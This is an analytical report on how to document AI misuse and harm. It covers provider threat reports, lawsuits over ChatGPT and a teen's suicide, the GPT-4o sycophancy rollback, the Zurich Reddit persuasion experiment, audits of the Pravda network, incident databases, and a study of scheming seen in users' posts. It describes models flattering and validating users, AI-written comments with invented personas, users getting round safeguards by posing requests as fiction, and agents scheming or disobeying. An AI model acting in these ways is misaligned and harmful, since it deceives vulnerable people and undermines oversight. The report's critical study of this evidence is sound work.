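The dating apps are among the easiest cases to investigate. Someone could look up who registered the domains, take the app packages apart and check whether the brands share a server. This would show that one operator ran the network, though probably not that Claude wrote the messages. The published totals are consistent with each other. About 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people is an average of at most about 94 each over two weeks, which is believable for a dating app.

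In the French case, Anthropic observed that the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Outsiders can check this if the pages or archived copies survive. Anthropic traced the network to a named advertising agency, but said it couldn't confirm which customers had paid for the content and that it had found no evidence of government direction.

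The evidence for the Russian state media case is less durable than it looks. One link labeled "Archived" leads to archive.today, whose operator had altered archived pages. Another leads to the live post on X, which the account's owner can delete.

The word "indicators" also covers very different things. The indicators for the dating apps are addresses that a company can look for in its logs. The list for a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders includes "aligned state priorities" and "target categories", which nobody can search for in a log. Such entries may help other AI companies recognize similar users, but a victim can't use them to confirm an attack.

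The Yemen case shows how much a provider may have to infer from a conversation. Anthropic concluded that a field test had failed because the users came back within hours and asked Claude to help work out why. The inference is sensible, and "appears to have failed" is the right wording.

Anthropic also tied some of its findings to outside sources. A group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and, according to Anthropic, independently confirmed who was involved. A tip is weaker corroboration than a separate discovery, because investigators who start with a name may read ambiguous evidence as confirming it. In a Kenyan case, the tip came from OpenAI, which had seen related activity on its platform. Two providers can support each other's findings because they have separate account records.

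Anthropic now grades its confidence more finely than it did in 2025. It had high confidence that one influence operation was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It had only low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of a state agency. Distinguishing contractors from state agencies is useful, but Anthropic rarely explains why its confidence is low rather than medium.

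### Matching a model's output to public posts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) relies heavily on combining the provider's records with public evidence. OpenAI searches online for text that a suspicious account generated. In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

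One short match could be a coincidence, but six from the same batch are strong evidence that the text got from the ChatGPT user to those accounts, provided the model wrote it before the tweets appeared. OpenAI could not confirm how it got there. The same people may have run everything, or whoever ran the accounts may have bought the content. To check the match, a reader needs the tweets, the original output and the time the model produced it. In another case, OpenAI did give the order of events. A Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October, and news sites published it the next day.

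The most popular of the six tweets had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the fact that AI wrote the text. The comparison suggests that followers mattered, but it can't show whether AI helped, because AI wrote all six. To test that, OpenAI would need to compare them with similar tweets that people wrote for the same accounts.

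In October 2025, another user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several sites from late October. The hashtag appeared with memes that OpenAI didn't think its models had made. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views.

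The hashtag is good evidence because it was so obscure that someone outside the campaign was unlikely to know it. OpenAI also matched the user's description of a fake obituary for a Chinese dissident with real posts from 2023. That match is weaker evidence because the user could have read about the false death claims in an earlier report by the US broadcaster Voice of America.

Much of what OpenAI learned about the wider Chinese effort, including its hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, came from the user's own status reports. People who write such reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. In its account of a romance scam in Cambodia, OpenAI warned that it couldn't verify the scammers' figures. Yet it introduced the scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", although it later described the impact in terms of hundreds of *targets* at a time, many of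 whom would never have paid.

### Rating an operation's reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate how far an influence operation has spread using the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from Category One to Category Six. Content in Category One stays in one community on one platform. In Category Three it reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four it reaches mainstream media. Anthropic put the operation linked to the United Arab Emirates in Category Three and said a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

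A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. OpenAI put the Rybar operation at the top of Category Three, although the network's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. It put a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of the campaign's articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions or comments.

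The ratings also depend on whose coverage counts as a breakout. Anthropic gave Category Four to the Central African operation, which broadcast daily on a radio station that Wagner had reportedly created and funded, but Category Two to an Iranian opposition network with its own television and radio broadcasts. This is apparently because other local news outlets carried the Central African material. That distinction is defensible, but readers can judge it only if the report names the outlets.

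The scale also rates a whole operation, including its human writers, paid advertisements and existing followers, so a Category Four rating is not evidence that AI caused the spread.

### AI use, ability and identity

Like the ransomware paper, company reports of misuse often merge three claims: that the attacker used AI, that AI made the attacker more capable, and that the attacker was a particular person or group.

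Malware sometimes shows that an attacker used AI, even without the provider's transcripts. Google examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and follows the instructions it gets back. The prompt is written into the program, so anyone with a copy of the program can read it.

Google had much less evidence when it found a criminal group's script for getting around two-factor authentication. The script exploited a *zero-day*, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, though it didn't believe the model was Gemini. Its evidence was the script's tidy textbook style, its many explanatory comments and an invented severity score.

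These clues support the claim that a model wrote the script, but not that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it, then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google added that language models are good at finding this kind of logical error, which makes its explanation possible, but people find such errors too. "High confidence" seems right for the claim about the script but too strong for the claim about the flaw. Google did not name the affected product, so outsiders can't examine the flaw. The security company Volexity was more open about the limits of such evidence, acknowledging in a 2025 report quoted by The Stack that no single clue can prove the use of a language model.

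Readers may soon learn very little from evidence that an attacker used AI. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Google researchers who make the assumption in its title. If they are right, the important question is whether AI made a difference.

Anthropic calls this difference *uplift*, and defines it as the boost in capability from AI, or how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Capability can increase without a matching increase in harm. GTG-1002, for example, may have become much faster and still succeeded against only a handful of its targets. Companies usually rely on an expert's guess about what would have happened without AI. Klein estimated that the GTG-1002 campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people.

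In some cases, it is easier to compare what the user did with what they could have done without the model. The user who approached Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic, but Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The user could hardly have held those conversations alone, although an interpreter or ordinary translation software might have done some of this. In a bird flu case, Anthropic judged the uplift limited because the researcher had used weaker models, mainly for clerical help with data analysis and study design. For hacking, a company could hire security testers to attack practice networks with and without the model, then publish the difference in time and success.

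Identity is hard to prove because account records can point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model, so the accounts belonged to the victims of the theft. Users also lie about themselves. One said he worked for a US defense manufacturer, but Anthropic concluded he was associated with a Chinese one. In an Iranian case, Anthropic believed users who repeatedly named their institutions, partly because official document footers and public sources supported their claims. A company should explain which of a user's statements it believed and why, because otherwise it can accept the ones that fit its theory and dismiss the rest.

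### Good and bad reasons for leaving things out

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A prompt that got past a model's safeguards may work for other attackers. A description of how the AI company caught one group may teach others to avoid detection. A victim may not want its customers to know about a breach. In the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries because the people involved are working scientists. It did not assert that they intended harm, and naming them could have put them in danger.

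These reasons don't apply to most of what the GTG-1002 report left out. Anthropic could have given the exact number of successful intrusions, said whether the victims had confirmed them, and shown how it calculated the 80–90% figure without helping an attacker or exposing a victim. Publishing server addresses does tell attackers which of their machines investigators have found. But they will already know something is wrong once the company bans their accounts, and Anthropic published such addresses for several groups in 2026.

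Companies also benefit from reporting misuse. A report that an attack needed a powerful model advertises that model, and fear of such attacks helps sell defenses. Anthropic's 2025 report recommends that security teams try using AI for defense. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which announced the company's November threat report, also promotes its security product, Google AI Threat Defense. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta also had an interest in the matter, because it had released open models.

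A motive doesn't make a report false. Anthropic also admitted things that hurt it, including that criminals and spies had got past its safeguards and that, in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Its statement that it found no malicious hacking on its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, needs more support because it favors the company. Readers would need to know how thorough the search was, as with the company's scans of its own test transcripts.

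A company most needs to publish evidence when it accuses a competitor. Anthropic's September report alleges that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Readers shouldn't have to rely on Anthropic's word for this. With the exact dates, customers who had saved their Kimi answers could compare them with Claude's and publish the results.

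## How can manipulation by or through AI be documented?

Manipulation is harder to document than a computer intrusion. A bank that suspects an intrusion can look for traces by comparing its files with yesterday's backup, but nobody has a similar record of what a person believed before he started talking to a chatbot. The person also may not think that anything happened to him.

A report that claims manipulation must show four things: what the person saw, that the influence was deceptive or exploitative, that the person's beliefs or behavior changed, and that the AI helped cause the change. Good advice that changed someone's mind does not meet the second requirement, and a lie that nobody believed does not meet the third.

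### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their *Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT started as a homework helper, became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide methods. In the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they blame deliberate design choices, including flattery, humanlike language and a memory feature that stored personal details.

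OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, the company argued that a full reading of the chats supports this denial. It also said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The Raines' lawyers quote many of the messages, but with ellipses and rows of asterisks between some exchanges. In one exchange, they replace ChatGPT's reply with a bracketed note saying that it initially resisted and provided crisis resources. Elsewhere they acknowledge that ChatGPT answered a series of openly suicidal messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", but they don't quote the suggestions. In their opening summary, they also end a quotation from one of ChatGPT's last replies with a full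 stop, although their longer quotation of the same reply continues with a condition.

These cuts don't necessarily make the excerpts misleading. After the reply in brackets, Adam wrote that he was building a character, and ChatGPT then answered the question it had just resisted answering. A reader who saw the missing reply might not think better of ChatGPT, but only someone with the whole conversation can judge whether the excerpts are misleading.

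The lawyers also give two dates for one exchange. In the summary, they write that ChatGPT told Adam five days before his death that he did not owe his parents survival. In the detailed account, they place the same words in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. A timestamped log would show when the exchange took place.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal and quoted extracts in its own filing. For a while, the public could therefore read only the extracts each side had chosen. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision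 on what to make public.

### Counting words in a chat log

Both sides and the press have used totals to summarize the conversations. The Washington Post's figures come from account data that the family's lawyers supplied, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The Raines' lawyers | Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
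| The Raines' lawyers | ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| The Raines' lawyers | Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| The Washington Post | ChatGPT's warnings against suicide | 74 |
| OpenAI | Times ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help | More than 100 |

The last two totals may both be right, because advice to talk to a relative could count as directing someone to help without counting as a warning. A reader needs the counting rules and a list of the messages to check the totals.

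The lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT usually writes much longer messages than its users and a reply that gave a suicide hotline number could also count as a mention.

The lawyers say OpenAI's systems scored the flagged messages in real time, with 23 scoring above 90%. If somebody instead ran the same software on the chats afterwards, the scores show only what it could have detected while Adam was alive, not what it did detect. OpenAI's internal records would show when the messages were scored. The lawyers also say the photograph Adam uploaded in his last conversation scored 0%, which suggests that the software failed to flag it, not that OpenAI ignored a warning.

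### What the complete log can and can't settle

A complete log is most useful for establishing the order of events. OpenAI argues that Adam repeatedly got around ChatGPT's safeguards. The Raines allege that ChatGPT taught him how, by offering to help if his request was for a piece of writing. The log would show who brought up fiction first, provided it includes deleted conversations and saved memories.

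It would also show when the warnings came. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes Adam's father seeing helpline messages "again and again" in the chat, so there is little dispute that they appeared. Their timing matters because a hundred warnings spread evenly over seven months would mean something different from a hundred that stopped before the last night.

The two sides' evidence about Adam's history also differs less than their arguments do. The amended complaint itself quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI uses such statements as evidence that something else caused his death. But a long-standing vulnerability doesn't rule out manipulation, since manipulation can consist of exploiting a vulnerability.

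Neither the excerpts nor the full log can prove what caused the death. The lawyers point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, after OpenAI loosened its rules on discussing self-harm on 12 February. The looser rules could have caused the increase, but so could his worsening condition. Comparing many users before and after 12 February would help to separate these explanations, which one user's log can't do. The log also leaves out most of what he read elsewhere and what other people told him.

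A verdict would depend on a somewhat different question, because California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only one.

### The later lawsuits

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. They alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. If such warnings exist, they are evidence of what OpenAI knew about the risk, but not of what happened to any particular user.

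The evidence needed to document manipulation depends on whether a chatbot is alleged to have validated a belief or convinced someone of it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one lawsuit over the killing alleges that ChatGPT *validated* his belief that she was spying on him, and another that it *convinced* him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". If ChatGPT validated a belief, he may already have held it, and the question is whether he would have acted on it anyway. If it convinced him, there should be a time before the conversations when he didn't believe it, which relatives' memories or old messages could show.

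The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three ChatGPT sessions. The count alone doesn't show who introduced the words or what ChatGPT wrote about them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) also describes a painting by Mathias with a message about "the flourishing mind" on the back. If he wrote the message after those sessions, it would be some evidence that the conversations had influenced his thinking. "Eudaimonia" would have been better evidence because it is a rarer word.

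The California cases are still at an early stage. A court coordinated them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases because they share questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which is on the plaintiffs' side. This procedural step does not decide who is right. In June, the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) warned that the plaintiffs' motion, which summarizes eight of the cases, is a partisan document. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). On 1 December, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

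Eight US states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That charge may be easier to document than manipulation, because it depends mostly on what OpenAI told the public and how its product behaved, and the states can argue it without proving what changed one person's mind.

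### The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has confirmed that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, one fault that bears on these cases. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

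OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of how the sycophantic update got through its checks. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

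The trial shows why manipulation is hard to measure by asking users. It relied on ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. A comparison based only on these measures would make a manipulative model look like an improvement.

Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had criticized OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. That praise is fair with regard to the process, but OpenAI didn't say how often the model gave sycophantic answers before and after the update, or publish examples that outsiders could rerun. It called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It also didn't say that the update had harmed anyone, although it acknowledged that such behavior can raise mental health concerns.

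Outsiders also supplied evidence. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. This shows that the model would write them, but not that a real patient received such a reply. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and compared it with the one used after the rollback, looking for changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI traced the fault to training, and it had edited the system prompt on the Sunday night as an emergency fix. The differences he found may therefore come from that fix and not explain the flattery.

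The dates limit what the confirmation can prove in court. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so he never used the version that OpenAI withdrew. His parents' amended complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote that about the April update. A less noticed passage, in which OpenAI says it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", supports their case better. It suggests that OpenAI was concerned about earlier versions, but it doesn't establish how those versions behaved.

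### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers can measure persuasion much better when they control who sees which messages. A team at the University of Zurich did this without telling the people involved. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025.

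Some of the AI accounts invented personal histories. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counselor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. These false claims make the deception easy to establish, because readers believed they were talking to people with relevant experience.

The team's measure of persuasion was the *delta*, a mark that the author of a post gives to a comment that changed their view. It assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of AI comment. Its unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported these results:

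| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized, using guesses about the author's age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| Generic, using only the post | 17% |
| Community style, from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

In the headline result, AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This is the weakest comparison in the table because the human comments were not randomly assigned. People choose which posts to answer, and many write a quick remark or arrive after the discussion has ended. The comparison among the three AI conditions is much sounder, and it suggests that personalization added very little.

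A delta is also a limited measure. It records that someone acknowledged a change of view, which may be slight, on a forum whose members come to have their views challenged. It doesn't show whether the change lasted. The experiment did not compare comments with and without the invented histories, so it can't show how much of the effect came from those histories.

The researchers decided not to publish their results formally after a public outcry. The university's ethics committee had already issued a warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit had threatened legal action. Outsiders with copies of the comments can still check many of the quotations and deltas. But without the team's full data, they can't check how it assigned comments, which ones it excluded, or whether the percentages are right. Withholding publication may be a reasonable penalty for experimenting on people without their consent,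 but it leaves a much-quoted result that nobody has properly reviewed.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

Someone can also try to manipulate people through a chatbot by planting material where the chatbot will find it. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in many languages, apparently more for search engines and AI systems than for human readers. Two audits in 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether this works.

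NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In August, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
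| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, asked repeatedly |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers citing the network's sites | 12% | 8% |

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from someone who wanted to spread it. A chatbot that repeated false claims in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to leading questions and 70% of answers to malicious requests would score 33% on an audit with equal numbers of each, but 5% on an audit with only neutral questions. Both figures would be correct, but only the second would describe what an ordinary curious user is likely to see.

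The rate also depends on which claims are tested. NewsGuard started from falsehoods that it knew the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mostly in "data voids", subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered and on which a search turns up little else. An auditor can therefore raise the rate by choosing more obscure claims or lower it by choosing more familiar ones.

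The third difference is how the audits scored answers. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had counted answers urging caution about a claim as disinformation. In their own audit, most of the answers that cited the network's sites marked the claims as disputed or unverified. Citations are easier to count consistently than falsehoods, and the two audits found fairly similar citation rates, at 12% and 8%.

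An answer that repeats a false claim doesn't show that the Pravda network was the source, since the chatbot may have found the claim elsewhere. A link to one of the network's pages is better evidence. For stronger evidence still, auditors could block those sites from the chatbot's search, ask the same questions, and check whether the false answers disappear. Neither audit involved real users, so they can't show that anyone believed the answers. Both tested models that companies have since replaced, so the rates they found don't describe the chatbots of late 2026.

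### From a group to one person

These cases fail at different elements. In the Raine case, the log may eventually be complete, but the effect of ChatGPT will remain in dispute. The Zurich team had a measure of changed views but kept its data. The Pravda audits recorded only what chatbots wrote. A report on manipulation should give evidence for each element separately:

| Element | Good evidence | Common but weak substitute |
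|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | A complete log with times and saved memories, captured as for any disputed conversation | Selected excerpts |
| Deception or exploitation | A false statement or identity, or use of a weakness that the person had revealed | A warm or flattering tone |
| A change in belief or behavior | Messages, diaries or actions from before and after | Hours of use, or word counts |
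| A difference made by the AI | A randomized comparison with similar people, or close timing with other causes ruled out | The person's own log |

The fourth element is where controlled experiments are most useful, but they measure groups. To apply one to a single person, an investigator can estimate how many of the changes would not have happened otherwise:

share due to the influence = (rate with it − rate without it) ÷ rate with it

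In the Zurich draft, 18% of personalized comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic ones. If a personalized comment changed someone's mind, the chance that personalization made the difference is therefore (18 − 17) ÷ 18, or about 6%. This assumes that personalization never put off anyone whom a generic comment would have persuaded. If it did, it must have won over more of the others to reach the same 18%, and the chance would be higher.

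The same formula gives 83% for personalized AI comments compared with human ones, but that figure is unreliable because the comparison wasn't randomized. A fair experiment that found such a large gap would be strong evidence about one person, if that person resembled the participants, saw the same kind of message and changed in the way the experiment measured. Evidence from the person's own life would still have to fit, such as a message sent to a friend the next day that repeats the chatbot's argument.

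Experiments can't support such a claim when they measured a very different outcome. Measuring changes of opinion on a debating forum doesn't show whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, and an experiment that could show this would be unethical.

In a case like that, researchers can still test the chatbot. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's results, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single questions but 73.5% of the time in longer dialogues. The dialogues may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines first sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This evidence makes it more plausible that ChatGPT gave Adam the replies his parents describe, though a court can't use it to determine what he would have done if ChatGPT had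 answered differently.

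## What do incident databases and official forms do with claims that are not yet established?

Incident databases and official forms often have to describe an event before anyone has settled the facts. The AI Incident Database, for example, already holds a press report about Adam Raine's death, though the courts may take years to decide what caused it. Waiting for a verdict would make a database useless as a warning, but publishing every accusation as fact would spread errors that other people would then include in their counts.

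### How the AI Incident Database records an allegation

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules the database's editors have followed since October. The editors record public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether each one is true.

Incident databases store reports separately from incident IDs. A *report* is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, stored with its title, author, date and text. An *incident ID* is the editors' summary of the event, usually about 500 characters, with the reports attached. Twenty articles about one crash are stored as twenty reports of one incident. Editors may remove advertisements and menus from a report, but they may not reword it without saying so, so a reader who doubts the summary can compare it with the sources.

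The wording of the summary depends on how far the facts have been established:

| What the sources contain | How editors word it |
|---|---|
| An accusation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly" or "reportedly" |
| An admission of the event, but not of wider wrongdoing | The event as fact, with caution about disputed causes or harm |
| A formal finding by a court or regulator | The finding as fact, naming the court or regulator where useful |
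| A settlement without an admission | The wrongdoing remains "alleged" |
| A dispute over whether AI made a video or recording | The judgment, with the name of whoever made it |

Under these rules, an editor can state as fact that OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, because the company admitted it. The claim that ChatGPT caused a death must stay "alleged" while the lawsuits continue, and even after a settlement if it includes no admission.

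Editors prefer to open a new record with a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. Their second choice is an independent report with clear sourcing, and their third is a specialized or local source with facts that nobody else has. Their last choice is a first-hand social media post, for cases where it is the only direct evidence and can be preserved or corroborated. Between sources of similar quality, they take the earliest one that isn't behind a paywall.

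This ranking could mislead without the wording rules. A complaint ranks near the top because it is a court filing, but it is primary evidence only of what the plaintiffs allege. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and still protect it from blame.

Editors must also apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause. The test excludes a leak of employee data from a company's AI program if ordinary poor access controls caused it. It would also exclude a ransomware attack in which the criminals used a chatbot only to correct spelling in their ransom note.

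The test fits awkwardly with the policy of not ruling on facts, because an editor has to judge what would have happened without the AI, often from press reports alone. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that the true answer may be impossible to know. "Probably" is a reasonable standard for deciding what to include, but researchers shouldn't cite an incident's inclusion as proof that AI made the difference.

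The guide defines near harm narrowly. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event counts, because something outside the system prevented an injury. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count. Proofs of concept that nobody has used against a real target are normally classed as "issues", so PromptLock would be an issue. Editors normally exclude totals that nobody can trace to particular events, so the MIT Sloan paper's 80% figure would not have been recorded as an incident.

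### One event or many?

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and found many that were hard to catalogue. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no clear start because it is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions. It has no clear end either, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

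Repeated failures cause a similar problem. The database has separate entries for a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and one that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But reports often group crashes together without the technical details needed to tell them apart, as with a US regulator's investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

In other cases, it is hard to identify any one person who was harmed. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any single viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate may have been serious. The editors include such cases, but Paeth and colleagues think they may be the hardest to compare with others.

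Some facts are also permanently missing. An outsider may not know how many people a system affected, and the company may not know either if its logs were incomplete or destroyed. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reporting. One classification scheme used with the database handles this by marking each technical label "known" or "potential" and keeping the supporting text. At the time of the study, annotators had applied it to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

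Under the 2026 guide, editors add a later lawsuit, recall or official inquiry to the existing record. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, that is still one incident. Editors classify a new event as a *variant* if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If nobody knows which system was involved, they normally just link the two records.

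A coordinated campaign can be a single incident, although editors may give one part of it a separate record if that part has its own date, victim or consequences. The fake dating apps that Anthropic reported, which contacted at least 25,000 people, could therefore count as one incident, as could a single court filing with an invented citation.

### Why a count is not a rate

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that depends much more on automation. According to *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025), a commercial service collects news from around the world, and its software groups the articles into incidents and classifies the harm. The headline and summary come from the article whose publisher has the most web traffic. This favors popular outlets over first-hand ones, almost the reverse of the AI Incident Database's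 preference for primary documents.

A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so AIAAIC can include events that the OECD would call hazards. But the Dutch scandal developed over years, so "sudden" describes it poorly.

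Ledford looked for incidents involving workers in two of these collections. The OECD monitor returned 600, with 6,744 news reports. In the AI Incident Database he found 57. It would be wrong to conclude that the OECD had found ten times as much harm, because the two searches differed in almost every respect:

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when | United States, January 2023 to August 2024 | The whole database, 721 incidents |
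| How Ledford selected incidents | The monitor's automatic label for affected workers | Keyword searches, then his own judgment |
| Harms that had not happened yet | Included, at 35% of the total | Excluded |
| Disputes inside AI companies | Could be included | Excluded |

Removing the future threats alone would cut the OECD figure from 600 to about 390. Ledford's keywords also varied in precision. All six incidents found with "scheduling" concerned harm to workers, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" did. Coverage was uneven too. The Hollywood strikes received heavy press attention, and arts and entertainment had an unusually large share of the incidents involving workers. Ledford concluded that neither collection was detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers.

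A rate needs a denominator:

rate of harm = harmful events ÷ occasions on which harm could have happened

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use the incident database's counts as comparative safety rates, since large companies, wealthy countries and English-language news are probably overrepresented. Counts also don't account for how much each system is used. For example, if a database lists 40 incidents for a chatbot with 100 million conversations and 10 for one with 5 million, the recorded rates are 0.4 and 2 per million, so the chatbot with fewer incidents has the higher rate. Even these rates are reliable only if people reported the same share of failures for both chatbots. Merging two duplicate company names can also change a company's total without any new event.

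### Scheming cases from users' posts

News reports miss many small failures, such as a coding agent that deletes the wrong files. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London, looked for these in users' own posts. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for chatbot conversations and agent sessions that appeared to show scheming, with funding from AISI. They also accepted "scheming-related" behavior, in which a system disobeyed without hiding anything or concealed something without pursuing a goal of its own. Most of their selection was automatic:

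| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Keyword search for posts with an image or a chatbot share link, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 stayed | 895 posts |
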